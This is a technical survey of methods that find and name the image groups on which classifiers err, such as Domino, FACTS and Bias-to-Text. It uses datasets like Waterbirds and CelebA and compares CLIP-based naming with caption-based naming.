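# Naming error slices and spurious attributes with vision-language models

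## Error slices, spurious attributes and what a name claims

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge one by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it gets right, but a classifier with high accuracy can still do badly on a particular group of pictures. For example, one classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds (the rest). It gets about 97% of its test pictures right, but it often labels a gull as a landbird when there are trees in the background, because nearly every waterbird in its training pictures had water behind it.

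An error slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute and on which a model does worse than it does overall. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers slices in object detection and segmentation, uses much the same definition. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires accuracy on the slice to be lower than accuracy on the remaining data by more than a set margin, which was ten percentage points in its experiments. It also requires the slice to be coherent, meaning that its images share an attribute that a person could recognise and describe. Without that condition, the best slice would be the set of all the model's mistakes, which is uninformative.

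A slice discovery method takes a trained model and labelled data and returns candidate error slices. Older methods returned groups of images and left a person to work out what the images had in common. Domino was the first to also supply a phrase describing each group, but people read more into the phrase than the method has shown.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The bird classifier comes from a dataset that researchers still use often. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The background is a spurious attribute, a property that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. The other 5% are bias-conflicting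 images, which break the usual pairing of class and spurious attribute.

Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The average hides this gap because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Misclassifying four in ten images from a group that small lowers the average by only about half a point. The network fit all its training images perfectly, including those 56, but often failed on new images of waterbirds on land.

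The second standard dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the annotators recorded it. The correlation was already in the photographs rather than created by pasting images together. Most blond celebrities in the collection are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man. The same kind of network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

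Those scores are from 2019, and methods have changed since then. *UNBOX* (2026) reports 88.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after retraining with attributes that it named from the classifier's output probabilities alone. The datasets are still in use and have the same quirks. The official Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so tuning a method on it gives a hint about where the slices are. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids this by drawing its validation images from the training set. On CelebA, it uses gender as the label and has blond men as one of the slices to find, so a "CelebA result" means little unless the reader knows the task.

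### Comparing a picture with a phrase

To describe a slice in words, a program needs a way to check whether a word fits an image. The usual tool is a joint image–text embedding, a vector space in which an image and a phrase that describes it lie close together. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, a type of vision-language model, which is a model that handles images and text together.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, scores all N × N image-text combinations, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. With batches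 of 32,768 pairs, each step included more than a billion false pairs.

The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the division is unnecessary, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each vector has three numbers instead of CLIP's several hundred. The gull among the trees becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), the phrase "a bird in a forest" becomes (0.5, 0, 0.87) and "a bird on a lake" becomes (0.3, 0, 0.95). The forest phrase scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the lake phrase 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the forest phrase fits better.

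A score of 0.30 is high in practice, even though the scale runs from −1 to 1. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports values generally between about 0 and 0.4, and never a negative one. A single score therefore means little, so methods compare the scores of different phrases, or compare a phrase's average score over the misclassified images with its average over the correctly classified ones. These comparisons can also go wrong. When Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun phrase had been swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the 2021 version of CLIP scored the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs.

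An embedding can only rank phrases that somebody supplies, so it cannot produce "bamboo" if that word is not on the list. A captioner, a model that writes a sentence describing an image, needs no list. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, ran captioners on images of waterbirds that a classifier had got wrong and extracted the common words, including "forest", "woods" and "bamboo". The dataset's annotations list these backgrounds only as "land", but Sagawa and colleagues did put some of those birds in front of bamboo.

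All five captioners that Kim and colleagues compared produced "forest" and "bamboo", but only one produced "rainforest". All five also produced "man" for the misclassified blond faces. The approach can fail badly on images other than everyday photographs. For example, their default captioner described a "broken nose" when given chest X-rays.

### Four things that "forest" might mean

Suppose the word "forest" has come out for the misread waterbirds. Somebody who reports it may be claiming any of four things:

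1. The word fits the images shown. Most of the misread waterbirds in the pile have trees behind them.
2. The model does worse on all images with the attribute. Waterbirds in forests, including those outside the pile, get lower accuracy than waterbirds in general.
3. Changing the attribute changes the prediction. Put the same gull in front of a lake and the classifier answers "waterbird".
4. A correlation in the training data taught the model to use the attribute. The classifier relies on backgrounds because 95% of its training waterbirds had water behind them.

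Each claim needs more evidence than the last, and it is easy to slide from the first to the fourth without noticing.

We can check the first claim by looking at the images in the pile or by using an embedding. This takes little effort, but it is of very little use on its own, because "bird" also fits every image in the pile, and the keywords that Kim and colleagues extracted did include "bird" and "species".

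Testing the second claim requires images from outside the pile, especially ones the model got right. The pile was chosen for its errors, so it can't show how well the model does on forest pictures in general. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people read the output of slice discovery methods, found that a description can match most images in a slice even when the model doesn't underperform on the full set of images that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice.

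The performance gap settles the matter. It is the accuracy on all images of a class minus the accuracy on those with the named attribute, and it can be calculated from figures that Kim and colleagues report. Their classifier got about 75% of all waterbirds right and 61.5% of those associated with "forest", a gap of about 14 points. For blond faces, accuracy was 86.0% overall and 38.2% for "man", a gap of about 48 points.

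Even a large gap does not establish the third claim. "Player" was another keyword for the misclassified blond faces, and accuracy on faces with that keyword was 27.8%, lower than for "man". The hair classifier may be responding to sport, but it seems more likely that the faces a captioner describes as players are mostly men's, in which case removing the football shirt would not change the predictions. Finding out requires an intervention test, which changes only the named attribute and checks whether the predictions change. This is easy with Waterbirds, where the birds are cut-outs and anyone can paste the same gull onto a lake, but much harder with faces, because nobody can change the apparent gender of a photographed person and leave everything else the same.

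The fourth claim is about history, and a correlation in the training data is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always came in its own colour. A network trained on these images to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images without the pairing, while one trained on data without the pairing scored 96.4%. When they made colour the target and the digit the spurious attribute, the pairing was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation. Their explanation is that a network picks up a spurious attribute only when it is easier to learn than the target, and colour is easier to learn than shape.

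The reverse can also happen. Sagawa and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images, which may have given it biases that did not come from the bird data. The evidence needed is therefore the comparison Nam and colleagues made, between a model trained with the correlation and one trained without it. The recent paper *CB-SLICE* does separate some of these questions, testing whether a method recovers the known slices and, separately, whether its keywords faithfully explain why the model errs.

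### Why the name is usually the opposite of the cue

The keyword "man", found for the blond class, describes the images that the classifier gets wrong, not the feature that it uses to detect blond hair. The classifier relies on signs of "woman", so it labels blond women correctly and misclassifies blond men. A captioner applied to the errors therefore describes men. Kim and colleagues note that their keywords are technically the opposite of the biased concept. Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise define the slice that a correlation produces as the set of images where C ≠ Y, with C standing for the cue and Y for the label, both 0 or 1.

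The classifier relies on the background for both kinds of bird. Misclassified waterbirds yield the name "forest", and misclassified landbirds yield "ocean". Accuracy on the "ocean" landbirds is 44.4%, compared with about 90% for landbirds in general.

This pattern is less consistent when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Kim and colleagues found the word "flower" for ants that a classifier had called bees. The flower is in the picture and seems to be a cue for the wrong class, not an opposite of anything. With only two classes this distinction disappears, because any evidence against "waterbird" is evidence for "landbird".

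Some slices are also hard to name because their images share the absence of a cue. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The slice that matters is the untreated patients, who share the lack of a drain. Captioners seldom mention what is missing from a picture.

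### Correlation, rarity and wrong labels

The slices discussed so far all come from spurious correlations, but slices can have other causes. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and sorted them into three types by source: correlation, rarity and wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier listed a fourth, visual signs too subtle for the model to learn well.

Rare slices can go wrong because they carry little weight in training. In a set of hip X-rays, a model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases. The name "cervical fracture" describes what the model misses and gives no reason to infer a hidden cue. Rarity alone doesn't reliably explain errors, though. Metal hardware, which is easy to see, appeared in only about 11% of a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, yet the model did better on those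 images (AUC 0.98) than on the whole set (0.91).

The sources also overlap. Waterbirds on land are both bias-conflicting and rare (56 images), so low accuracy on them does not show which property causes the errors. An equally rare kind of gull photographed over water would help to separate the two. If the model classifies that gull well, rarity is the less likely cause.

Wrong labels can mislead a model in training. In the same bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease was the most common subgroup that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list, at 43%, and the model's AUC on it was only 0.76. Just 60% of those cases were labelled abnormal, but the signs of the disease are also subtle, so the labels may not be the only cause of the low AUC. Wrong labels can also make correct answers count as errors when the model is scored. Kim and colleagues found ImageNet pictures of bees labelled "fly".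 The classifier answered "bee", which was scored as an error, and the resulting keyword was "bee". The name is the right answer here, and retraining the model to say "fly" would make it worse.

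## Grouping errors in a joint image–text space and matching each group to a phrase

A classifier's mistakes rarely have a single cause. Some misclassified waterbirds may be in front of trees, others may be in poor light, and a few may have wrong labels. No single phrase describes all of these errors, so Domino first sorts the images into groups and then finds a phrase for each group. It uses a joint image–text embedding for both steps.

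Domino needs labelled images from outside the training set, because a network that fits its training set perfectly has no errors there to group. Eyuboglu and colleagues embedded everyday photographs with CLIP. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so for X-rays they trained embeddings on chest images paired with radiologists' reports (89,651 pairs in one case). Domino then compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.

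### How Domino forms the groups

Each image now has an embedding z, a true label y and a prediction ŷ. Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several groups and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. Each group j has a size P(j), a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over embeddings, a set of probabilities for the labels and another for the predictions. The fit maximises

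ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to each group and recalculating every group's averages with those probabilities as weights.

The weight γ controls the trade-off between grouping images that look alike and grouping images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. At γ = 0, the algorithm does not use the labels or predictions and groups images by appearance alone. A high γ tends to produce groups in which the classifier makes the same mistake throughout, even if the images have less in common.

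Suppose a classifier mislabels a gull as a landbird, and the gull could belong to either of two equally large groups of waterbirds. Group A fits the gull's picture twice as well, but the classifier labels 60% of group A and 90% of group B as landbirds. With γ = 1, the gull more probably belongs to A, with odds of 1.2 (2 × 0.6) to 0.9. With γ = 10, the predictions favour B by (0.9/0.6)^10, or about 58 to 1, which outweighs A's twofold advantage in picture match.

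Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. This is less extreme than it sounds, because P(z | j) is a product of 128 factors, one for each number in the embedding, while the label and the prediction supply one factor each. They advise lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the classifier isn't doing badly on them.

Starting from groups based on appearance alone produced final groups that mixed errors with correct answers. Domino instead starts each group almost entirely from one combination of true label and prediction, such as waterbirds classified as landbirds. Two classes give four combinations, so each combination gets at least six of the 25 groups that Domino fits by default.

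Many of those groups will hold images that the classifier gets right. To find the groups with errors, Domino compares the mix of labels in each group with the mix of predictions and returns the groups where the two differ most. This comparison can miss errors that cancel out. If half of a group were waterbirds classified as landbirds and the other half landbirds classified as waterbirds, every prediction would be wrong, but the group would score zero because both mixes would be fifty-fifty. Domino makes this unlikely by starting each group from one kind of error.

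### From a group to a phrase

To name a group, Domino averages the group's image embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference.

In a made-up example, each vector has three numbers, which stand roughly for bird, trees and water. The average waterbird is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the average of the misread group is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), so subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0.4, −0.4). The list contains "a gull" at (1, 0, 0), "a forest" at (0, 1, 0) and "a lake" at (0, 0, 1).

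| Phrase | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| a gull | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| a forest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a lake | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Without the subtraction, the top-ranked phrase is "a gull", which fits the correctly classified waterbirds just as well. The bottom of the ranking can also reveal a missing cue. "A lake" scores far below zero because the images in the group show less water than those in the class as a whole.

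Including the group in the class average does not change the order of the phrases. If the group makes up a share s of its class, the difference between the group average and the class average equals (1 − s) times the gap between the group and the rest of the class. The top phrase therefore describes how the group differs from the rest of its class. This step does not use the errors, so if the pictures in a group happen to be darker than average, "night" can rank first whether or not darkness has anything to do with the mistakes.

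*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does the subtraction earlier, removing the class average from every image before clustering, so that the clusters form around the surroundings more than the main object. It also replaces the phrase list with a generative vision-language model, which takes a collage of images from each cluster and describes it in five words, ranked by importance.

### Where the phrases come from

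The user has to supply Domino's list of phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". For faces, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, had a language model fill them in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 phrases the model rated most plausible. For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 texts from physicians' reports.

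These choices limit which descriptions the algorithm can return. A list of single words can yield "grass" or "white" but never "a white cat on grass". The algorithm returns the nearest phrase even when nothing on the list is close, so users should check the scores as well as the top-ranked phrase. In the original tests, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in roughly 35 to 41% of cases with natural images, depending on the type of slice.

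The phrase list also affects comparisons between methods. *CB-SLICE* compared its own method with Domino, using the same concepts for its method and for Domino's phrases. This is fair to both, but the result gives little indication of how Domino would perform with a list written by someone who didn't know the dataset.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, did without groups. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. This is a simple model that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two sets of points. Its score for an embedding x is

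h(x) = w · x + b

where a negative score predicts an error. The vector w, at right angles to the boundary, is the failure direction.

Jain and colleagues scored captions with the same formula. They started from a reference caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific caption c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They scored the difference between the two embeddings (c − r), scaled to length 1, and named the failure after the caption with the most negative score. Subtracting r removes "person" and leaves the moustache. This serves the same purpose as Domino's subtraction, but on the text side.

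They tested this on a classifier that tells old faces from young ones. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the support vector machines flagged as likely errors. The top captions, chosen from about 300 combinations of age, gender and facial features, also picked out gender.

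A second test used twenty broad classes, each with one of its five subclasses made rare, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption naming the rare subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes, compared with 20% for random guessing, but each list had only five captions and always included the correct one.

One advantage over Domino is a built-in measure of how consistent the errors are, based on how accurately a linear rule predicts them on held-out images. If the rule can't predict them, there is probably no simple pattern to name. The rule's accuracy rose when Jain and colleagues strengthened the correlation between age and gender.

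This method is limited to one direction, w, per class. If a classifier fails on waterbirds in forests and also on waterbirds at night, w has to represent both failures, and the best caption may describe only the more common one or neither. Jain and colleagues left separating multiple failures to future work.

LADDER, a later method summarised in *CASPER* (2026), finds a direction even more simply. It takes the difference between the average embeddings of the correctly classified and misclassified images in a class, and retrieves sentences that indicate the attributes behind the errors.

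### Strengthening the correlation first

A classifier may rely on the background and still get many of the bias-conflicting images right, which leaves few errors to group. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by training a second network that relies more heavily on the correlation between background and class. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes this network towards simple rules, such as using the background when it is easier to learn than the bird.

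To choose the penalty, they tried five values and kept the one at which the probability of the true label varied most within a class. High variance suggests that the class has split into images that fit the shortcut and images that don't. On their hardest dataset, training accuracy on the two kinds of image differed by 0.1 points for an ordinary network and 23 points for the strongly penalised one.

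FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class, so a group can't contain two classes. It also replaces Domino's predicted label with the network's full set of output scores, which carry more information. To name each group, Yenamandra and colleagues captioned its images and took the most frequent keyword, so FACTS needs no phrase list.

FACTS, Domino and failure directions were compared on NICO++, a collection of photographs arranged for the comparison into six broad classes and six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. In the hardest version, 95% of the images with a given context belonged to one class, which left 30 bias-conflicting combinations to find. The measure was precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the true slice. FACTS scored 0.62, Domino 0.27 and failure directions 0.19. FACTS and Domino tied at 1.0 on Waterbirds and at 0.9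 on CelebA, which both have at most one such slice per class.

When Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) kept the per-class grouping but used output scores from an ordinary network, precision fell to 0.36, so most of the improvement came from the strengthened correlation.

The groups in FACTS come from the second network, and Yenamandra and colleagues show images that this network gets wrong and an ordinary network gets right. A FACTS group is therefore an error slice of the original classifier only if that classifier also does worse on it. FACTS also needs the training data, whereas Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, and FACTS assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute.

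### Embedding only the regions that influence the prediction

CLIP embeds the whole picture, including many details that don't affect the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) removes some of these before embedding. It uses Grad-CAM, which computes from a network's gradients how much each region contributes to a given class, and masks the regions below a threshold. If a classifier mislabeled a gull because of the trees in the picture, the mask would ideally leave the trees and remove most of the gull.

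The idea depends on the heatmap covering the spurious attribute. Marani and colleagues checked this on CelebA by outlining the hair and the face in each picture. For bias-conflicting images, the hot regions overlapped much more with the face than with the hair, although the task was to recognise blond hair.

The masking can be applied before other methods without changing them. With Domino, it raised precision at 10 from 90% to 92% on Waterbirds and from 87% to 90% on CelebA. I would not read much into gains this small, because two points is a fifth of an image in a list of ten, and Domino without masking scored 100% on Waterbirds in the FACTS experiments. The gains for FACTS on NICO++ were larger, at four to six points.

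Masking can't help when the cue is spread across the whole image. For example, hospitals may use scanners that produce slightly different brightness or noise, and Marani and colleagues say their method will not detect a correlation of that kind.

### Groups without Gaussians

A Gaussian group is a rounded cloud of points, but images that share an attribute may not form one. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give an example from CelebA. Blond men are a narrower group than blond people, but their embeddings have a higher variance (39.6 against 36.2), so they would score as less coherent on a measure based on straight-line spread.

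Their alternative is to count neighbours. They link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space and define the manifold compactness of a group as the average number of links per image that stay inside it. The algorithm then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours images that the classifier handles badly, and the second favours images that are neighbours of each other. The weights may add up to no more than a set share α of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the slice. To get another slice, the user removes the first one and runs the algorithm again.

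On the blond class, the classifier did about equally badly on this slice and Domino's, with accuracies of 33.8% and 34.6%, against 76.4% for the whole class. The new method's slice was more coherent, since its sampled images were all of men, compared with a little more than half of Domino's. Yu and colleagues also report higher compactness, but their algorithm maximises it. Planted slices provide better evidence. On those due to correlation, the new method's precision at 10 was 47.4%, against 36.2% for Domino.

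The method is slower (39 seconds versus 1.3 on about 3,000 images), and it returns images without a phrase. Yu and colleagues described the image slices by looking at them, but a user could pass the images to Domino's naming step or to a captioner. The method needs only a loss for each image, so it also works outside classification. For a pedestrian detector, it returned a slice whose sampled images were all taken at night.

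*AIA²* (2026) also builds a nearest-neighbour graph from embeddings combined with the model's predictions. It then divides the graph with the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely linked communities of different sizes.

### Choosing the number and size of the groups

None of these methods can determine how many slices there really are. Domino fits 25 groups and returns as many of the worst as the user asks for. FACTS fits 36 per class, or 216 on the six-class NICO++, and shows the six worst in each class. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra groups, can be used to choose the number automatically. *CASPER* describes a method by Olesen and colleagues that uses it.

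With too many groups, the same attribute appears in several of them. For example, three of the six worst groups that Yenamandra and colleagues found among blond faces were mostly blond men. A person can merge such groups by eye. Having too few groups is worse, because a single group then mixes attributes and its average embedding falls between them.

Suppose half the pictures in a group show gulls in forests and the other half show gulls on city streets. Let the embeddings of "a forest", "a street" and "a tree-lined avenue" be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and let the group's difference from its class be (0.3, 0.3). The forest and the street each have a dot product of 0.30 with this difference and the avenue has 0.43, so the highest-scoring phrase describes none of the pictures.

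Domino's model also assumes that every image belongs to exactly one group, although a gull can be both in a forest and in poor light. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which audits medical image classifiers using reports and metadata, allows a sample to belong to several groups.

Yu and colleagues fix the size of the slice instead of the number of slices. They set α to 5% of the validation images when there are fewer than 5,000 and to 1% otherwise, values they say come from experience. On the blond class, the slice's accuracy rose from 19.2% at α = 1% to 33.8% at 5% and 67.7% at 30%. The accuracy of a discovered slice therefore means little unless its size is also reported.

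### Slices that the data does not contain

No setting helps if the validation images don't include the slice. If none of them shows a waterbird in snow, the method can't find that group, even if the classifier would do badly on it.

Very rare slices are nearly as hard to find. A validation set of 1,199 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, which is very few points for estimating a Gaussian in 128 dimensions. The official validation set has far more because it splits backgrounds evenly, but few people with a new classifier will have a set like that. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and advise also running standard evaluations on representative test sets.

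## Mining keywords from captions of misclassified images

Domino and failure directions both depend on a ready-made list of phrases. Bias-to-Text (B2T), which Kim and colleagues published at CVPR in 2024, instead captions the images that the classifier gets wrong and looks for words that recur in those captions.

### From a pile of errors to a scored keyword

B2T normally handles one class at a time, in four steps:

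1. Run the classifier on the class's validation images and split them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Caption the wrong ones.
3. Extract the most prominent words and short phrases from those captions.
4. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the wrong images than the right ones.

The keywords can come from only a few captions. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds, and the classifier gets 75.6% of them right, so the keywords for that class come from the captions of the other 65 or so. The default captioner, ClipCap, feeds CLIP's embedding of an image into a language model, which writes captions such as "biological species in a bamboo forest". The wording is odd because the makers of ClipCap's training captions had replaced many names with general terms.

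For the third step, Kim and colleagues use YAKE, an algorithm that needs no training and ranks words by simple statistics, such as how often and where they occur. They allow phrases of up to three words and keep at most 20 keywords per class. YAKE removes near-duplicates, but the setting is loose enough that "species", "biological" and "biological species" all appear in the waterbird list.

Frequency alone would make "biological species" look like an important finding, when ClipCap simply writes it about birds of every kind. The fourth step is there to catch such words. For a keyword a, the score is

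s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

where sim(a, D) is the average cosine similarity in CLIP's space between the keyword and the images in a set D. This step compares the keyword with the pictures and doesn't use the captions, so a word gains nothing from being one of ClipCap's habits.

For the misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored close to zero. The formula as written can't produce 2.85, because two cosines can differ by at most 2. The supplement gives no scaling factor, but a factor of 100 would fit, and CLIP's example code multiplies cosines by 100. If the scores were scaled this way, the average cosine similarity to "bamboo" was 0.0285 higher for the misclassified waterbirds than for the correctly classified ones.

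The keyword "forest" scored 2.12 in the supplement. It would get that score if, for example, its average cosine similarity were 0.2212 with the misclassified waterbirds and 0.2000 with the others, because the difference of 0.0212 is multiplied by 100. A gap that small is very weak evidence about any single image and becomes informative only as an average over dozens of them.

The supplement lists each keyword with its score and the classifier's accuracy. These are some of the entries for waterbirds, where accuracy on the whole class is 75.6%:

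| Keyword | Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| forest | 2.12 | 61.5 |
| tree | 1.45 | 41.7 |
| branch | 1.20 | 35.7 |
| species | −0.05 | 74.2 |
| area | −0.09 | 0.0 |
| bird | −0.36 | 62.5 |
| eagle | −0.69 | 95.5 |

Strongly negative scores are also useful because they can help identify the cue itself. "Actress" scored −1.28 for the blond class, which means that the blond faces the classifier gets right look more like actresses than the ones it gets wrong. "Actress" is close to the cue, while "man", at the top of the list, is its opposite.

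### Does a high score mean low accuracy?

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and what they call "subgroup accuracy", which is an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies), not the share of correct answers. In their supplement, they report −0.97 for blond faces and −0.98 for landbirds. Because of how accuracy is measured, these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be that a high-scoring keyword marks an error slice.

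For blond faces, the AUROC is 0.38 for "man" and 0.64 for "actress". The AUROC seems to be the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified image is closer to the keyword than a randomly chosen misclassified one. If so, the score and the AUROC summarise the same similarities over the same two sets of images, so they would correlate strongly for almost any list of words.

*Bias-to-Text* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, defined subgroup accuracy more simply, as accuracy on the images whose captions contain the keyword. The accuracies listed in the supplement appear to use this definition. Across each class's 20 keywords, the listed accuracies correlate much more weakly with the score, at about −0.6 for landbirds, −0.5 for blond faces and −0.1 for waterbirds.

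Part of the difference comes from small samples. An accuracy of 35.7% could be five correct answers out of 14, and the 0.0% for "area" may come from one or two captions. Without "area" and another keyword at 0.0%, the waterbird correlation is about −0.4. The caption-based figure of 62.5% for "bird" covers only the images whose captions use that word, although every image in the class shows a bird.

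Still, all six waterbird keywords and all 12 landbird keywords with positive scores have accuracies below that of their class. Further down the list, a keyword's rank only weakly predicts how badly the classifier does.

### The 2025 replication

In *Revisiting B2T* (2025), El Kayouhi and colleagues reran the method with the public code and their own reimplementations, and tried it on a new dataset. They tested five claims and confirmed three: B2T can tell whether a word represents a bias, it can extract such words from captions of misclassified images, and it outperforms other discovery methods. They partly confirmed a fourth, that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts improves its classifications. They rejected the fifth, that B2T identifies labelling errors.

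A replication can reproduce a comparison's result without showing that the comparison was fair. In the original, each method had to pick out the images in a known minority group, such as waterbirds on land. For B2T, Kim and colleagues first sorted the keywords under two headings, with "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch" under land and "ocean", "beach" and five others under water. CLIP then assigned each image to one heading. Domino had no keywords and was limited to two groups per class, far fewer than its default. B2T won clearly, but partly because people had grouped its keywords by hand.

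The claim about labels failed because the replication found no relevant labelling errors. Kim and colleagues had found real ones, including the bees labelled "fly", so the method can sometimes find them, but it is unreliable because a captioner can make the same mistakes as a classifier. For ImageNet's ants, the keywords from misclassified images include "bee", "spider", "fly" and "beetle". Some of those images may be mislabelled, but more likely ClipCap also has trouble recognising ants. When neither the caption nor the classifier's prediction matches the label, a person still has to check the image.

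### What captions lose

B2T can only find attributes that the captions mention. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an image's useful content captions preserve. They used 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. Vision-language models first answered the questions from the images. Each model then captioned the images, and a language model answered the same questions from the captions alone.

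Scores for the strongest proprietary models fell by 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points when captions replaced the images. Scores for open-source models fell by 11 to 32.4 points, and by more than 40 in the robot scenes. A model's ability to answer questions about an image did not reliably predict the quality of its captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored about one point apart on standard tests with images, but models that close could differ by up to 32 points when judged by their captions.

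These losses hurt keyword mining less than they suggest, because it doesn't need complete captions. If 40 of the 65 misclassified waterbirds have trees behind them and the captioner mentions the trees in only 15, "forest" will probably still reach the list. The harder case is an attribute that the captioner almost never mentions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't help then, because there is no keyword to score.

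These omissions are systematic. When Kim and colleagues captioned generated faces of blond celebrities, the captions mentioned long hair but left out short hair, presumably because it is ordinary. The word "long" was therefore frequent, although the pictures showed both lengths, and a search of the captions would not have revealed a slice of short-haired people.

Captions also use general words where specific ones would be more useful. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) found captions that described a "dotted pattern" only as a "pattern". They also had a language model decide from each caption whether a known attribute was present, then compared its answers with the dataset's annotations using F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases detected and has a maximum of 1. On Waterbirds backgrounds, F1 was 0.37 with BLIP-2 captions and 0.57 with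 captions from the newer LLaVA-NeXT. On CelebA's facial attributes, it was 0.27 and 0.62, respectively.

Choi and Lim's own detector, which reads features from CLIP's internal representation, scored 0.78 on the same backgrounds. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, because they used labelled training images to choose its feature and threshold, and the captioners had no such tuning. Still, an F1 of 0.57 for something as large as the background means many captions misdescribe it or omit it. These errors affect accuracy figures that depend on which captions contain a word more than they affect the discovery of the word.

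Captions of unusual images may contain nothing useful. The "broken nose" in the chest X-rays is the worst case. For satellite pictures, ClipCap wrote captions such as "a city from the air", which is accurate but useless because it would fit a large share of the collection. Kim and colleagues conclude that such domains need a specialised captioner.

In a milder failure, the name is wrong but still informative. Kim and colleagues also ran B2T on ImageNet pictures overlaid with artificial frost. The top keywords included "room", "glass" and "window", and one caption placed a chameleon on a window sill. ClipCap had apparently misidentified the frost as a pane of glass. A person who sees the pictures can work this out, but a program that takes the word "window" literally will search for pictures of windows.

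### Counting phrases across the whole dataset

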